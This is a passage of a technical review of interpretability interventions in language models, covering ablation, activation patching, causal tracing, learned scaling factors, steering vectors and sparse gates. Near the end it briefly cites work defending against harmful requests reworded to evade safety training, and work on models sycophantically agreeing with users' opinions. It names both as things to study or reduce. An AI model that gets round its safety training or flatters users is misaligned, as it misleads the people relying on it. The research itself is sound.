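The average squared distance under resampling is therefore twice that under mean ablation, for any component. Resampling should thus tend to have larger effects even if both values were equally realistic. Li and Janson's IOI results roughly fit this. Judging by their ratios for the median component, resampling did about 1.9 times as much damage as mean ablation. The expected factor is two if the loss grows with the square of the distance, as KL divergence does for small changes.

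A resampling result thus averages over interventions of many strengths. If a head's effect is larger on one sentence than on another, the head may matter more in that sentence, or the randomly drawn activation may have been further from the original. Repeating the draw for each sentence separates these explanations.

### Patching in both directions

Counterfactual patching pairs the original input with a chosen one instead of a random one. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching, denoising and noising, neither of which has to involve random noise.

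| | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Store activations from | the clean run | the corrupted run |
| Rerun the model on | the corrupted input | the clean input |
| Overwrite | one component with its clean activation | one component with its corrupted activation |
| Look for | components that restore the behaviour | components that break it |
| A positive result shows | the activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour | the activation was necessary to maintain it |

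The two directions of substitution can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that takes input from two others, A and B. In an AND circuit, C supports the right answer only if both A and B do, while in an OR circuit either is enough.

| Circuit | Denoising one component at a time finds | Noising one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
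| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

Restoring A in the AND circuit does not change the output because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A in the OR circuit does not change it because B is still intact.

Their worked example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it detects the combination. With random words as the corrupted input, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the results of everything before it. A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a point through which all the needed information passes, and can miss the parts upstream.

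Restoring an activation can leave the output unchanged even if that activation carries relevant information. In the Nobel example, restoring the head changes nothing, although the head carries half of the information. According to *PatchLens*, an unchanged output means that the relevant information was somewhere else, but this conclusion is safe only if no other component had to be restored at the same time.

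Noising has the opposite weakness, in that it makes a head look less important than it is when a backup head compensates for the loss. Under this self-repair, the head and its backup behave like an OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which self-repair made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is usually still visible.

Zero and mean ablation resemble noising, since they are also meant to break a working run. When their results differ from those of a denoising experiment, the cause may be the direction of the test rather than the replacement value.

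### What the choice of partner determines

Patching a component has no effect if its output is the same on both inputs. Defenders of patching see this as an advantage because it lets them vary one property and hold the rest fixed. For the sentence "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing it with an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, or with "The Louvre is in" to find where it represents the landmark. Ablation would affect both kinds of component, along with any that only represent that the sentence is about a location.

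The choice of corrupted input can change which heads appear to matter. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI sentences by replacing the second mention of the giver with the recipient's name. Patching single heads then detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, measuring the logit difference revealed all three, along with both Negative Name Mover Heads. But it no longer revealed the S-Inhibition Heads, which reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name.

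Sheng and Fu (2026) use IOI to make the same point in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*: different corrupted sentences can make different heads appear necessary, and we cannot tell from the model's behaviour alone whether the difference comes from its mechanism or from what each corruption leaves unchanged.

The partner also determines how far the patch moves a head's output. The made-up head outputs (4, 2) when the answer is Anne and (−4, 2) when it is Tom, so a partner that swaps their roles moves its output by 8. If the partner instead contains three unrelated names, the head might output (0, 2), which favours neither Anne nor Tom, and the patch would then move the output by only 4. Both experiments are counterfactual patching with s = 0, yet a head can have a larger effect in one than in the other without being more important.

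### Noise in causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng and colleagues, introduced causal tracing, the best-known use of noise, to search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The method uses the usual three passes. In the second pass, the model processes the same sentence with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as those of "Eiffel Tower". The noise has three times the standard deviation of token embeddings in a body of text. In the third pass, the researcher restores one residual stream vector from the first pass, at its original layer and token, and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

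The measure is the probability of the correct answer, averaged over ten draws of noise for each sentence. Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the probability without noise was 27.0%. With noise, restoring the most effective vector at the subject's last token brought it to 19.5% on average. The best layer differs between facts, so restoring the same layer for every fact gave a lower peak of 15.0%, around layer 15.

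Other researchers kept the setting of three standard deviations. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied it to 501 statements in another model, GPT-J. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses it, for models that generate text by filling in masked words. When tracing attention or MLP layers separately, the 2026 study restores several neighbouring layers at once because a single layer has little effect. Restoring layers together makes peaks clearer but harder to interpret, because each peak reflects the combined effect of the whole window. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring windows of three, five and ten MLP layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects.

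Unlike resampling or patching, noise has a continuous parameter, its standard deviation, which controls how far the embedding moves but not in which direction. A GPT-2 XL embedding has 1,600 entries, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 3σ to each entry moves the embedding by about 3σ × √1600 = 120σ, and this distance varies by only about 2% between draws. On average, any particular direction, such as the one from "Eiffel Tower" towards "Colosseum", accounts for 1/1600 of the squared distance, and the noise is as likely to point away from "Colosseum" as towards it.

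If the entries of each embedding behave like independent draws with standard deviation σ, the embeddings of two unrelated tokens are about √2 × 40σ ≈ 57σ apart. By this rough estimate, the usual noise moves an embedding about twice as far as replacing the word with a random one would.

No noise level is obviously correct. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer at levels only slightly below the usual one. Redwood Research adds that noise may have no effect on activations much larger than the noise. Because the noise is added at the embeddings, its size is also a poor predictor of how much the activation of a head ten layers later will change.

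### An early comparison of noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study remains the main direct comparison of these two ways to produce a corrupted run. For each model, they either added noise to the key tokens or replaced them with others that made an equally natural sentence. On GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of factual sentences and restored five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. On GPT-2 small, they used 500 IOI sentences and restored one attention head at a time.

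For factual recall, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement produced hardly any. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But when GPT-J did addition and subtraction, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

The IOI experiments suggest why the methods differ. The table shows what happened when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the giver.

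| Measure | Clean run | Name swapped | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original recipient's name | 48% | 3% | 13% |
| Name Movers' average attention to the recipient | 0.58 | same pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged | 0.26, against 0.21 to the giver |
| Recovered share after restoring the S-Inhibition Heads | n/a | 1.04 | 0.49 |

After a swap, the Name Movers work normally but copy the wrong name, whereas after noise they divide their attention almost equally between the names. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads fully repairs the effect of the swap but only half repairs the effect of noise, so the noise must have disturbed something else as well. Noise also made head 10 in the first layer, which reads the noisy embedding directly, appear to work against the right answer, although earlier evidence showed that it helps by detecting the repeated name.

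Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise can disrupt the mechanism under study, though they call their evidence for this explanation tentative. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists. Their main comparison used only one noise level, so it doesn't separate the effect of the kind of corruption from the effect of its strength. They tested only the direction from clean to corrupted, on models with at most 6 billion parameters.

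Stronger corruption can make harmful heads harder to detect, even with natural sentences. After the swap, the probability of the recipient's name is only 3%, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most three percentage points. Restoring one Negative Name Mover Head lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below the detection threshold. That head was detected using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

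### Where patching and ablation rank heads differently

Two studies from 2026 applied both kinds of test to the same heads. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. The study tested three attention heads in each of the model's 18 layers. In the first dataset, the model had to predict a·b + c. The table gives each head's largest effect in any layer, in standard deviations.

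| Head | Patching: largest restoration | Ablation: largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

The three heads are about equally important when measured by patching, but Head 2 is roughly five times as important as the others when measured by ablation. This effect is in a different layer from the one where patching has its largest effect.

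In the second dataset, the target was the square of the sum of 50 numbers. Ablation again ranked Head 2 first and Head 0 last, but Head 0 was the only head whose largest patching effect moved the prediction toward the clean one, closing 13.2% of the gap. The largest effects of restoring Heads 1 and 2 moved the prediction away from the clean one, by 25.5% and 18.5% of the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by those layers the corrupted run had diverged so far that a clean activation disrupted it further.

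These results don't settle which test is better. Patching restored clean activations in a corrupted run, whereas ablation damaged a clean run, so the comparison changed both the direction of the test and the replacement value. The AND and OR circuits show that direction alone can change how components rank. The study also covers only two synthetic datasets.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used both zeroing and substitution, so their method can show where the two disagree. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open language model, prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. A removal score measures how much of this change disappears when a set of attention heads is zeroed. A recovery score measures how closely the change can be reproduced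 by replacing the heads' outputs at one count with their average outputs at the other, in both directions. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

They searched for sets of heads that did well on the two scores together, and compared them with sets of the same size found using sensitivity alone.

| Order of symbols | Joint search: removal / recovery | Sensitivity search: removal / recovery |
|---|---|---|
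| Bs first | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 |
| Cs first | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 |
| Alternating | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
| Random | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 |

In every row, zeroing favours the set from the sensitivity search and patching favours the set from the joint search, though the differences are modest. Li and colleagues explain why neither score implies the other. Zeroing can remove an effect by disrupting the network generally, without showing that the heads carry the relevant information. Patching can change the answer even if other components would have preserved the effect had the heads been zeroed.

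### Making a substitution gradual

Each of these interventions becomes adjustable if the researcher stops partway. With a random or chosen input, that means a value of s between 0 and 1. For noise, the researcher can hold one random draw e fixed and add a fraction t of it, so that h' = h + te. The made-up head with output (4, 2) then gives:

| Source of the new value | Full strength | Half strength |
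|---|---|---|
| Random input | (−1, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Counterfactual partner | (−4, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Noise (0.7, −1.1) | (4.7, 0.9) | (4.35, 1.45) |

Half a counterfactual patch here equals a full mean ablation, because the mean lies midway between the partners.

The adjustment is a problem for defenders of substitution because it can give a component an activation it never produces. If a neuron outputs only 6 or 14, for example, the halfway point is 10, which it never outputs. Apart from the original activation, the full substitution is the only point on the line that the component is certain to produce on some input. Setting s to 0 is therefore less arbitrary for them than for someone who scales towards zero, although a realistic activation can still be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

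Chan and colleagues describe a way to vary an intervention continuously while keeping every activation realistic, though they warn that conceptual problems remain. In a generalised form of causal scrubbing, the hypothesis includes a probability for each swap, and an optimiser can adjust these probabilities by gradient descent. Changing the probability of a swap is different from interpolating between activations. If a researcher swaps one component's activation on a random 30% of runs, the average effect is 30% of the full effect, regardless of how the model would respond to a partial change in that activation.

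A researcher can learn more by choosing partner inputs that differ from the original by different amounts. Li and colleagues varied the number of Bs from 0 to 200 in steps of ten, and the model's preference rose roughly linearly (R² between 0.91 and 0.95, depending on the order of the symbols). Zeroing the heads they had selected using inputs with 50 and 150 Bs reduced the slope by 65–90%. They also patched the same heads between other counts, such as 75 and 125. Those two inputs differ by half as many symbols as the original pair, so patching between them is a gentler intervention that still uses activations from real inputs. However, this method requires a property that varies by degree, unlike the name in an IOI sentence.

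## The case for learned scaling factors that strengthen, weaken or reverse

Substituting activations requires a second input, and doing it gradually with realistic activations requires inputs that differ by degree. Scaling requires neither, because it multiplies the component's own activation by a number. The case for scaling is that an intervention should control both the size and the direction of an effect. If a head promotes the right name, the model should do worse without it. Amplifying the head should also make the right name more likely, and weakening or reversing it should make that name less likely.

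Testing components by both weakening and strengthening them also helps to distinguish those that promote a particular answer from those that are necessary for nearly everything the model does. Zeroing a general-purpose component may well lower the right name's score, but doubling it is unlikely to raise that score.

### Scaling single heads by hand

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement followed by a question about it, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The model can answer with the capital it memorised in training (Warsaw) or the one in the prompt (London). To find attention heads that favour one answer, they multiplied each head's output by the model's output matrix and compared the head's direct contributions to the two cities' logits. In Pythia-1.4B,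 they picked out a memory head, which favours the memorised capital, and an in-context head, which favours the capital in the prompt.

They then multiplied the head's value vectors by a factor. A value vector is what a head reads from one token, and the head's output is a weighted mix of these vectors, so scaling them all by a factor scales the whole output by the same factor. For the memory head, −0.7 worked best on a small tuning set. Over all 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong capital, this factor raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Since the best factor was negative, reversing the head's output worked better than removing it.

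Yu and colleagues had much less success in the opposite direction, where amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only to about 50%. They suggest that scaling attention heads may not be enough here because MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. The result also didn't carry over to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, where the same head and factor made both kinds of answer rarer. The memory head mostly writes geographical words, so it probably helps the model recall capitals rather than memorised facts in general.

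Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They scaled only one term of each head's output. That output is the sum of a_j v_j over all tokens, where a_j is the head's attention weight on token j and v_j is the vector the head takes from that token. They multiplied the weight on the false word, "Google", by 5, which adds 4·a·v for that word and leaves the other terms unchanged. This moves the output off the line through zero and the original output, unless the head attends to nothing else.

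In GPT-2 small, changing this one weight in each of two heads raised the share of prompts where the true answer scored higher than the false one from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing it in three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Two groups repeated these experiments in 2025. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the share of true answers rises as the factor increases, then falls as the model starts to produce unrelated words. In GPT-2 small, a factor of 10 did slightly better than 5. Zhang and colleagues also warn in their survey that a scaling factor needs tuning by experiment and can have side effects.

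Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main result on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B but found a much weaker effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, either amplifying two heads that favoured the true answer or switching off the one that most favoured the false answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The effect in GPT-2 small also depended on the topic. The false answer remained more common in most categories, and the true answer overtook it mainly for products such as cars and software, whose names often include the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

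### The sign of the factor and the direction of the effect

Ortu and colleagues amplified two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the false answer, "Google", and lower its logit. Neither head raises the logit of the true answer, "Apple", by much, so amplifying them makes "Apple" the likelier answer mainly by suppressing "Google". Wang and colleagues had already named these two heads Negative Name Mover Heads.

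Data from Dotsinski and colleagues show this clearly. They rephrased the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") and counted GPT-2 small's answers to 4,329 prompts. Amplifying the two heads cut the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175, but the number of true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. In the other 1,400 or so cases, the model gave some other word. Rephrasing alone had brought the share of true answers to about half, roughly the share that amplification achieved with the original wording.

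Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads suppress false statements specifically or copying in general. When the prompt contained a true statement, strengthening the heads could suppress that too. The direction of the effect thus depends on the prompt as well as on the head and the factor.

| Heads | Factor | Change to the heads' contribution | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory head, Pythia-1.4B | −0.7 | reversed | away from the memorised capital |
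| Memory head, Pythia-1.4B | above 1 | amplified | towards the memorised capital |
| Two suppressing heads, GPT-2 small | 5, on one attention weight | amplified | away from the word in the prompt |
| Head favouring the false answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | removed | away from the word in the prompt |

The sign of the factor shows only whether the activation keeps its original direction. To predict the effect on the answer, a researcher also needs to know what the head contributed before scaling.

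### One learned number for each activation

To scale heads by hand, a researcher first has to choose the heads and then try out factors. Stoehr and colleagues attach a factor to every location under study and let an optimiser set them all together:

h' = h(1 + βα)

Here α is a learned number, with a separate value for each layer, token position and site. A site is one of three places to intervene within a layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, or the residual stream after both. β is a single number that applies to all locations, and the user can change it after training. With β = 0, the model runs as usual.

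If α = 0.5, the factor 1 + βα is 1.5 at β = 1, so the activation grows by half. The factor is 0.5 at β = −1, 0 at β = −2 and −0.5 at β = −3.

Two made-up heads show how several locations work together. Head A, from earlier examples, outputs (4, 2), where the first number is its push towards Anne over Tom and the second is its signal that a name comes next. Head B outputs (−3, 2), so it pushes towards Tom. Suppose training has given head A an α of 0.5 and head B an α of −0.5.

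| β | Factor for A | Output of A | Factor for B | Output of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (6, 3) | 0.5 | (−1.5, 1) | (4.5, 4) |
| 0 | 1 | (4, 2) | 1 | (−3, 2) | (1, 4) |
| −1 | 0.5 | (2, 1) | 1.5 | (−4.5, 3) | (−2.5, 4) |
| −2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | (−6, 4) | (−6, 4) |
| −3 | −0.5 | (−2, −1) | 2.5 | (−7.5, 5) | (−9.5, 4) |

Setting β to −2 zeroes head A's output, so the operator can perform zero ablation on that head. The same setting doubles head B's output. To zero a chosen set of components and leave the rest unchanged, as in circuit experiments, a researcher could set α to 1 for the chosen set and 0 for all other components, with β = −1.

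At β = −1, the two heads together favour Tom by 2.5, where they originally favoured Anne by 1. The answer reversed because head A became weaker and head B stronger. Both factors are positive, so each head still favours the same name as before. An activation reverses only when βα is below −1, which at β = 1 or β = −1 requires |α| > 1.

The signal that a name comes next stays at 4 throughout because one head's contribution rises by as much as the other's falls. Scaling a single head would change it. The sums change linearly with β because they leave out the response of later components.

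A scaling factor cannot add information that an activation lacks, whereas a steering vector can push the activation in any direction, including ones the component never uses. According to Stoehr and colleagues, this restriction makes the result easier to interpret. If scaling alone flips the answer, the model's activations already contained what was needed to produce the other answer, and the intervention changed only their relative strength.

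Scaling the residual stream has a less obvious effect than scaling one component's output. Components read a normalised copy of the stream, and normalisation removes its size. If the intervention multiplies the stream x at one position by a positive factor c, the components in the next layer receive the same input from that position as before. But once later layers have added y, the stream is cx + y, which points in the same direction as x + y/c. Doubling the stream at one position therefore amounts to halving everything later layers add there.

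### What the training objective rewards

The optimiser chooses the α values to maximise a sum of three terms, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The first term is effectiveness. Write LD₊ for the logit difference between the right and wrong answers at β = 1, and LD₋ for the same difference at β = −1. Then:

E = −average over prompts of [max(0, m − LD₊) + max(0, m + LD₋)]

The term is zero when the right answer leads by at least m at β = 1 and the wrong answer leads by at least m at β = −1. The researcher chooses the margin m. In the example with two heads, LD₊ is 4.5 and LD₋ is −2.5. With m = 3, the first part is zero and the second is 0.5, so E = −0.5. If both α values were 0, the logit difference would be 1 at both settings of β, and E would be −(2 + 4) = −6.

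The second term is faithfulness. Stoehr and colleagues call an intervention faithful if it leaves words other than the two candidate answers alone. They measure this with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the intervention (p₊ and p₋) and without it (p):

F = −average over prompts of [KL(p₊ ‖ p) + KL(p₋ ‖ p)]

This formula doesn't quite match the definition, because the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, including the two answers. Suppose the model originally gives Anne a probability of 49% and Tom 1.4%. An intervention that swaps these probabilities and changes nothing else would be perfectly faithful by the definition, but its KL divergence would be about 1.7. So the faithfulness term penalises a successful flip even when the probabilities of all other words stay the same.

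The third term is minimality, which is minus the sum of the absolute values of all the α values:

M = −Σ|α|

This L1 penalty tends to push unneeded values to zero or close to it. Penalising the number of non-zero values would be more direct, but is hard to do with gradient descent. The full objective is:

objective = E + λ_F F + λ_M M

The researcher picks the weights λ_F and λ_M, which set how much faithfulness and minimality count relative to effectiveness.

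Stoehr and colleagues set the margin to zero when they evaluate an intervention after training. An effectiveness of 0 then means that the right answer always wins (or ties) at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1. This tests both directions equally only if the model initially scores the two answers about the same. GPT-2 small already scores the right name higher on almost every IOI sentence, so an intervention that keeps it ahead passes nearly every time at β = 1. For IOI, the score therefore mostly measures whether β = −1 can make the model wrong. Questions about capitals test both directions better, because models are more evenly split between the memorised answer and the one in the prompt.

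### Results on two tasks

Stoehr and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B on two tasks. One was IOI and the other used conflicts about capitals, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", with Berlin as the right answer and Paris as the wrong one. They compared scaling with learned steering vectors, which they trained on the same objective:

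h' = h + βv

The vector v has as many entries as the activation, so it can change the activation's direction as well as its size, but steering requires more learned values than scaling. For example, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and activations with 1,600 entries. For a prompt of 19 tokens and one site per layer, scaling needs 48 × 19 = 912 learned values, while steering needs 912 × 1,600 = 1,459,200.

A highly effective intervention may be less faithful or less minimal, so they trained both methods on GPT-2 small with many combinations of m, λ_F and λ_M. They then looked at the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without being worse on the other. About half the points on the front for effectiveness and faithfulness came from each method, while about 85% of those on the front for effectiveness and minimality came from scaling.

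The 85% partly reflects how they counted. They define a minimal intervention as one that changes activations in only a few places, but their measure counts the learned parameters whose absolute value is at least 0.01. In GPT-2 small, where an activation has 768 entries, an intervention at a single location counts as 1 for scaling and up to 768 for a steering vector. The result shows that scaling achieves its effects with fewer learned parameters, but not necessarily that it acts in fewer places.

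Repeated training provides better evidence that size matters more than direction. Stoehr and colleagues fitted steering vectors five times on the same prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions each time, but where they changed the activations' length varied less. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern of these changes resembled that of the learned scaling factors, with changes at similar token positions.

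They also compared the heads singled out by the learned scalars with those that had been scaled by hand. In Pythia-1.4B, the scalars at the last token were high for many of the heads that a version of Yu and colleagues' attribution method picks out, and for some in earlier layers that this method tends to miss. In GPT-2 small, the scalars singled out heads similar to those of Ortu and colleagues. Such agreement may not show which heads a model relies on, since any optimised value also depends on the objective.

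### Scalars that depend on the activation

A fixed α applies to one token position. If training puts a large α on the seventh token because the right name appears there, the same α will strengthen whatever word comes seventh in the next prompt. New prompts must therefore have the same length as the training prompts and preferably the same structure.

The dynamic version computes α from the activation itself:

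α = g · (h / |h|)

The vector g is learned separately for each layer and site and shared across all token positions. Because h is divided by its length |h|, α depends only on the activation's direction. The factor α is largest when h points the same way as g, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

In the two-dimensional example, let g = (0.5, 0). For h = (4, 2), α is about 0.45, so at β = 1 the activation grows by 45%. For the partner's activation (−4, 2), α is about −0.45, so at the same β the activation shrinks by 45%. The vector g therefore acts as a detector, making the factor depend on which name the head favours, wherever that name appears in the sentence.

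The detector uses up much of the saving in parameters. For GPT-2 XL with one site per layer, the dynamic version has 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 learned parameters. This is far more than the 912 fixed scalars for a 19-token prompt, but about a nineteenth of the number for steering vectors. It also doesn't grow with prompt length.

Stoehr and colleagues trained all three methods in GPT-2 small on conflicts about capitals, then tested how well they generalised. The table gives their effectiveness scores (0 is best) on the training prompts, on new prompts with the same wording, and on prompts with a different template of the same length.

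| Method | Training prompts | New prompts | Different template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scaling | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

These results don't clearly support the abstract's claim that scaling "performs comparably with steering vectors in terms of effectiveness and faithfulness". The scores are average shortfalls in logits, added up over the two settings of β. On new prompts, the shortfall with scaling was 13 times that with steering vectors. Even on the prompts it was trained on, scaling often failed to produce the intended answer.

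The two findings can both hold because they compare different things. The Pareto front includes the best trade-offs over many settings, whereas the table uses one group of hyperparameters for all three methods, which may suit some better than others. The table also omits faithfulness, so the steering vectors may have changed unrelated words more. Stoehr and colleagues attribute the steering vectors' drop in effectiveness on test prompts to overfitting, caused by their many parameters. The table counts against this explanation, because effectiveness in the table fell by 0.06 for the steering vectors on new prompts and by 0.58 for scaling.

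All three methods did poorly on the different template. This is unsurprising for fixed scalars, which are tied to token positions, because the important words had moved. Steering vectors are also tied to positions but did better. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that much of the vectors' effect comes from the last token, where the model forms its answer whatever the wording. Dynamic scaling scored slightly better than the other two, but at −2.10 it was still far from reliable.

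The dynamic version also works on prompts of different lengths, unlike the other two methods. It performed best when the training and test prompts came from the same task, and training on a mixture of tasks gave comparatively good results on all of them.

### Patching scores as scaling factors

Scores from older methods can also serve as α values. Stoehr and colleagues replaced α in h' = h(1 + βα) with the score that activation patching gives each location, then varied β. They did the same with scores from attribution patching and direct logit attribution. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate patching's effects without carrying out each swap. Direct logit attribution measures how far an activation points towards one answer's entry in the output matrix and away from the other's.

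This was tried on GPT-2 small with one prompt about conflicting capitals. Scores from activation patching and attribution patching could steer the model between the two answers, and they also worked on a test prompt about a different country. Scores from direct logit attribution did not work on either prompt.

The general formula h' = r + s(h − r) makes the success of the patching scores less surprising. When s is close to 1, increasing it slightly changes the logit difference at a rate of gradient · (h − r). Attribution patching estimates this quantity with the partner's activation as r. For scaling, r is zero, so the rate is gradient · h. If an optimiser starts with every α near zero and its objective is only the logit difference, its first steps follow gradient · h. The two quantities will be similar wherever the partner's activation has only a small component along the gradient.

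This suggests that an experiment at one fixed strength can be informative about other strengths. Patching at s = 0 identified locations where a continuous change would also affect the answer. The scores have no meaningful unit, though, so they may need a β of 0.1 or 20 to do what learned scalars do at β = 1. In Stoehr and colleagues' example, the scores from direct logit attribution were on a much larger scale than the others. They propose fixing the scores and then learning a suitable β, but leave this for future work.

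They also argue that learning the values is usually faster than patching every location separately, and that the optimiser adjusts all locations together, so it can account for interactions such as those in the AND and OR circuits.

### Small models and many settings

Besides m, λ_F and λ_M, the researcher has to choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the batch size, the number of prompts and the amount of random noise in the initial α values. Stoehr and colleagues report that these choices strongly influence the result. More noise, a larger margin, longer training and a weaker L1 penalty each move the scalars further from zero, so α values from experiments with different settings are not directly comparable.

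They reply that patching also involves awkward choices, such as how much noise to add to the corrupted run, and that some settings in their own method give the user helpful control. Raising λ_M, for instance, produces a sparser set of scalars that is easier to read. But the researcher's choice of λ_M then partly determines how many locations appear to matter.

The experiments were small. The largest model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks used short synthetic prompts with two candidate answers. Stoehr and colleagues expect no problems with larger models beyond the extra computation. Hand-set scaling had a weak effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which gives some reason to doubt this, but that experiment changed only one or two heads. If the behavior depends on more heads in the newer model, a method that can adjust all of them together might still succeed.

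### Scaling channels and neurons

Later work applied factors to smaller parts of the model. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, used scaling to make language models more reliable at refusing harmful requests reworded to get past their safety training. They selected a few attention heads and learned a separate factor for each channel, or entry, of each head's output vector.

Scaling each channel separately is more flexible than multiplying the whole vector by one number, because it can also change the vector's direction. For the head that outputs (4, 2), the factors (0.5, 1) give (2, 2), which halves the push towards Anne and leaves the signal for a name intact. The factors (−1, 1) give (−4, 2), the activation from the partner sentence. In a real head, a channel rarely matches a single meaning. Park, Park and Kang can merge the learned factors into the head's output weights, so the scaled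 model takes no longer to run.

In all four models tested, learned scaling made the attacks succeed less often than zeroing the same heads did. Some advantage is to be expected, because the optimiser could have chosen zero for every channel. Well-trained factors should therefore do at least as well as zeroing on the objective they were trained for. But in three of the models, scaling led to more refusals of harmless requests than zeroing did, and in one it badly damaged general knowledge. The full method therefore keeps the factors only while it fine-tunes the model to refuse, and then removes them. This preserved general knowledge, but the models still refused more harmless requests than before.

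In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled individual MLP neurons to study two faults of language models: getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with whatever opinion the user states. They used a classifier to select a small set of neurons linked to each fault, then multiplied those neurons' activations by a factor. They also tried adding to the activations instead.

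A neuron's activation is a single number, so on any input where it isn't zero, scaling can change it to any value that addition can. If the neuron outputs 2, multiplying by 3 and adding 4 both give 6. If it outputs 0.1 on another input, multiplying by 3 gives only 0.3, while adding 4 gives 4.1. Scaling therefore has its largest effect on inputs where the neuron is already active, and none where it outputs 0.

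## The case for learned gates between keeping and removing

A researcher looking for a circuit wants a list of the components that matter, and each component is either on the list or not. Learning a continuous strength for each component may still be the best way to find that list. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have 2^144 possible subsets, about 2 × 10^43, so nobody can try them all. Testing heads one at a time is feasible, but it misses interactions such as those in an OR circuit.

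Gates, which are scaling factors that range from 0 to 1, make it manageable to search for the components to keep. The model's output changes smoothly as a gate closes, so gradient descent can adjust all the gates at once, and the gradient for each gate depends on the current values of the others. On this view, intermediate values are useful mainly for the search, and the final choice for each component can still be to keep or remove it.

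### How random gates settle at 0 or 1

Gradient descent may leave a gate at 0.3, and the researcher then has to decide whether the component belongs in the circuit. An L1 penalty like the one Stoehr and colleagues use doesn't solve this, because it also shrinks the gates of components the model needs. A penalty on the number of open gates would leave those gates at 1, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

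Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, got round this by making each gate random. The optimiser learns a number a that sets the odds, not the gate's value itself. On each pass through the model, a random draw u between 0 and 1 then determines the gate:

v = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + a) / T)

w = 1.2v − 0.1

gate = w, cut off at 0 and 1

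The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and T is a fixed setting called the temperature. The second line stretches that range to −0.1 to 1.1, and the cut-off then sets many gates to exactly 0 or exactly 1. With a = 0 and T = 0.5, draws of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.73 and 1. At these settings, the gate is exactly 0 on 23% of draws and exactly 1 on another 23%. Lowering a to −4 raises the share of zeros to 94%.

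Louizos and colleagues call this the hard-concrete distribution. The probability that a gate is open at all changes smoothly with the parameter *a*, so the training loss can include a penalty on the sum of these probabilities instead of the number of open gates.

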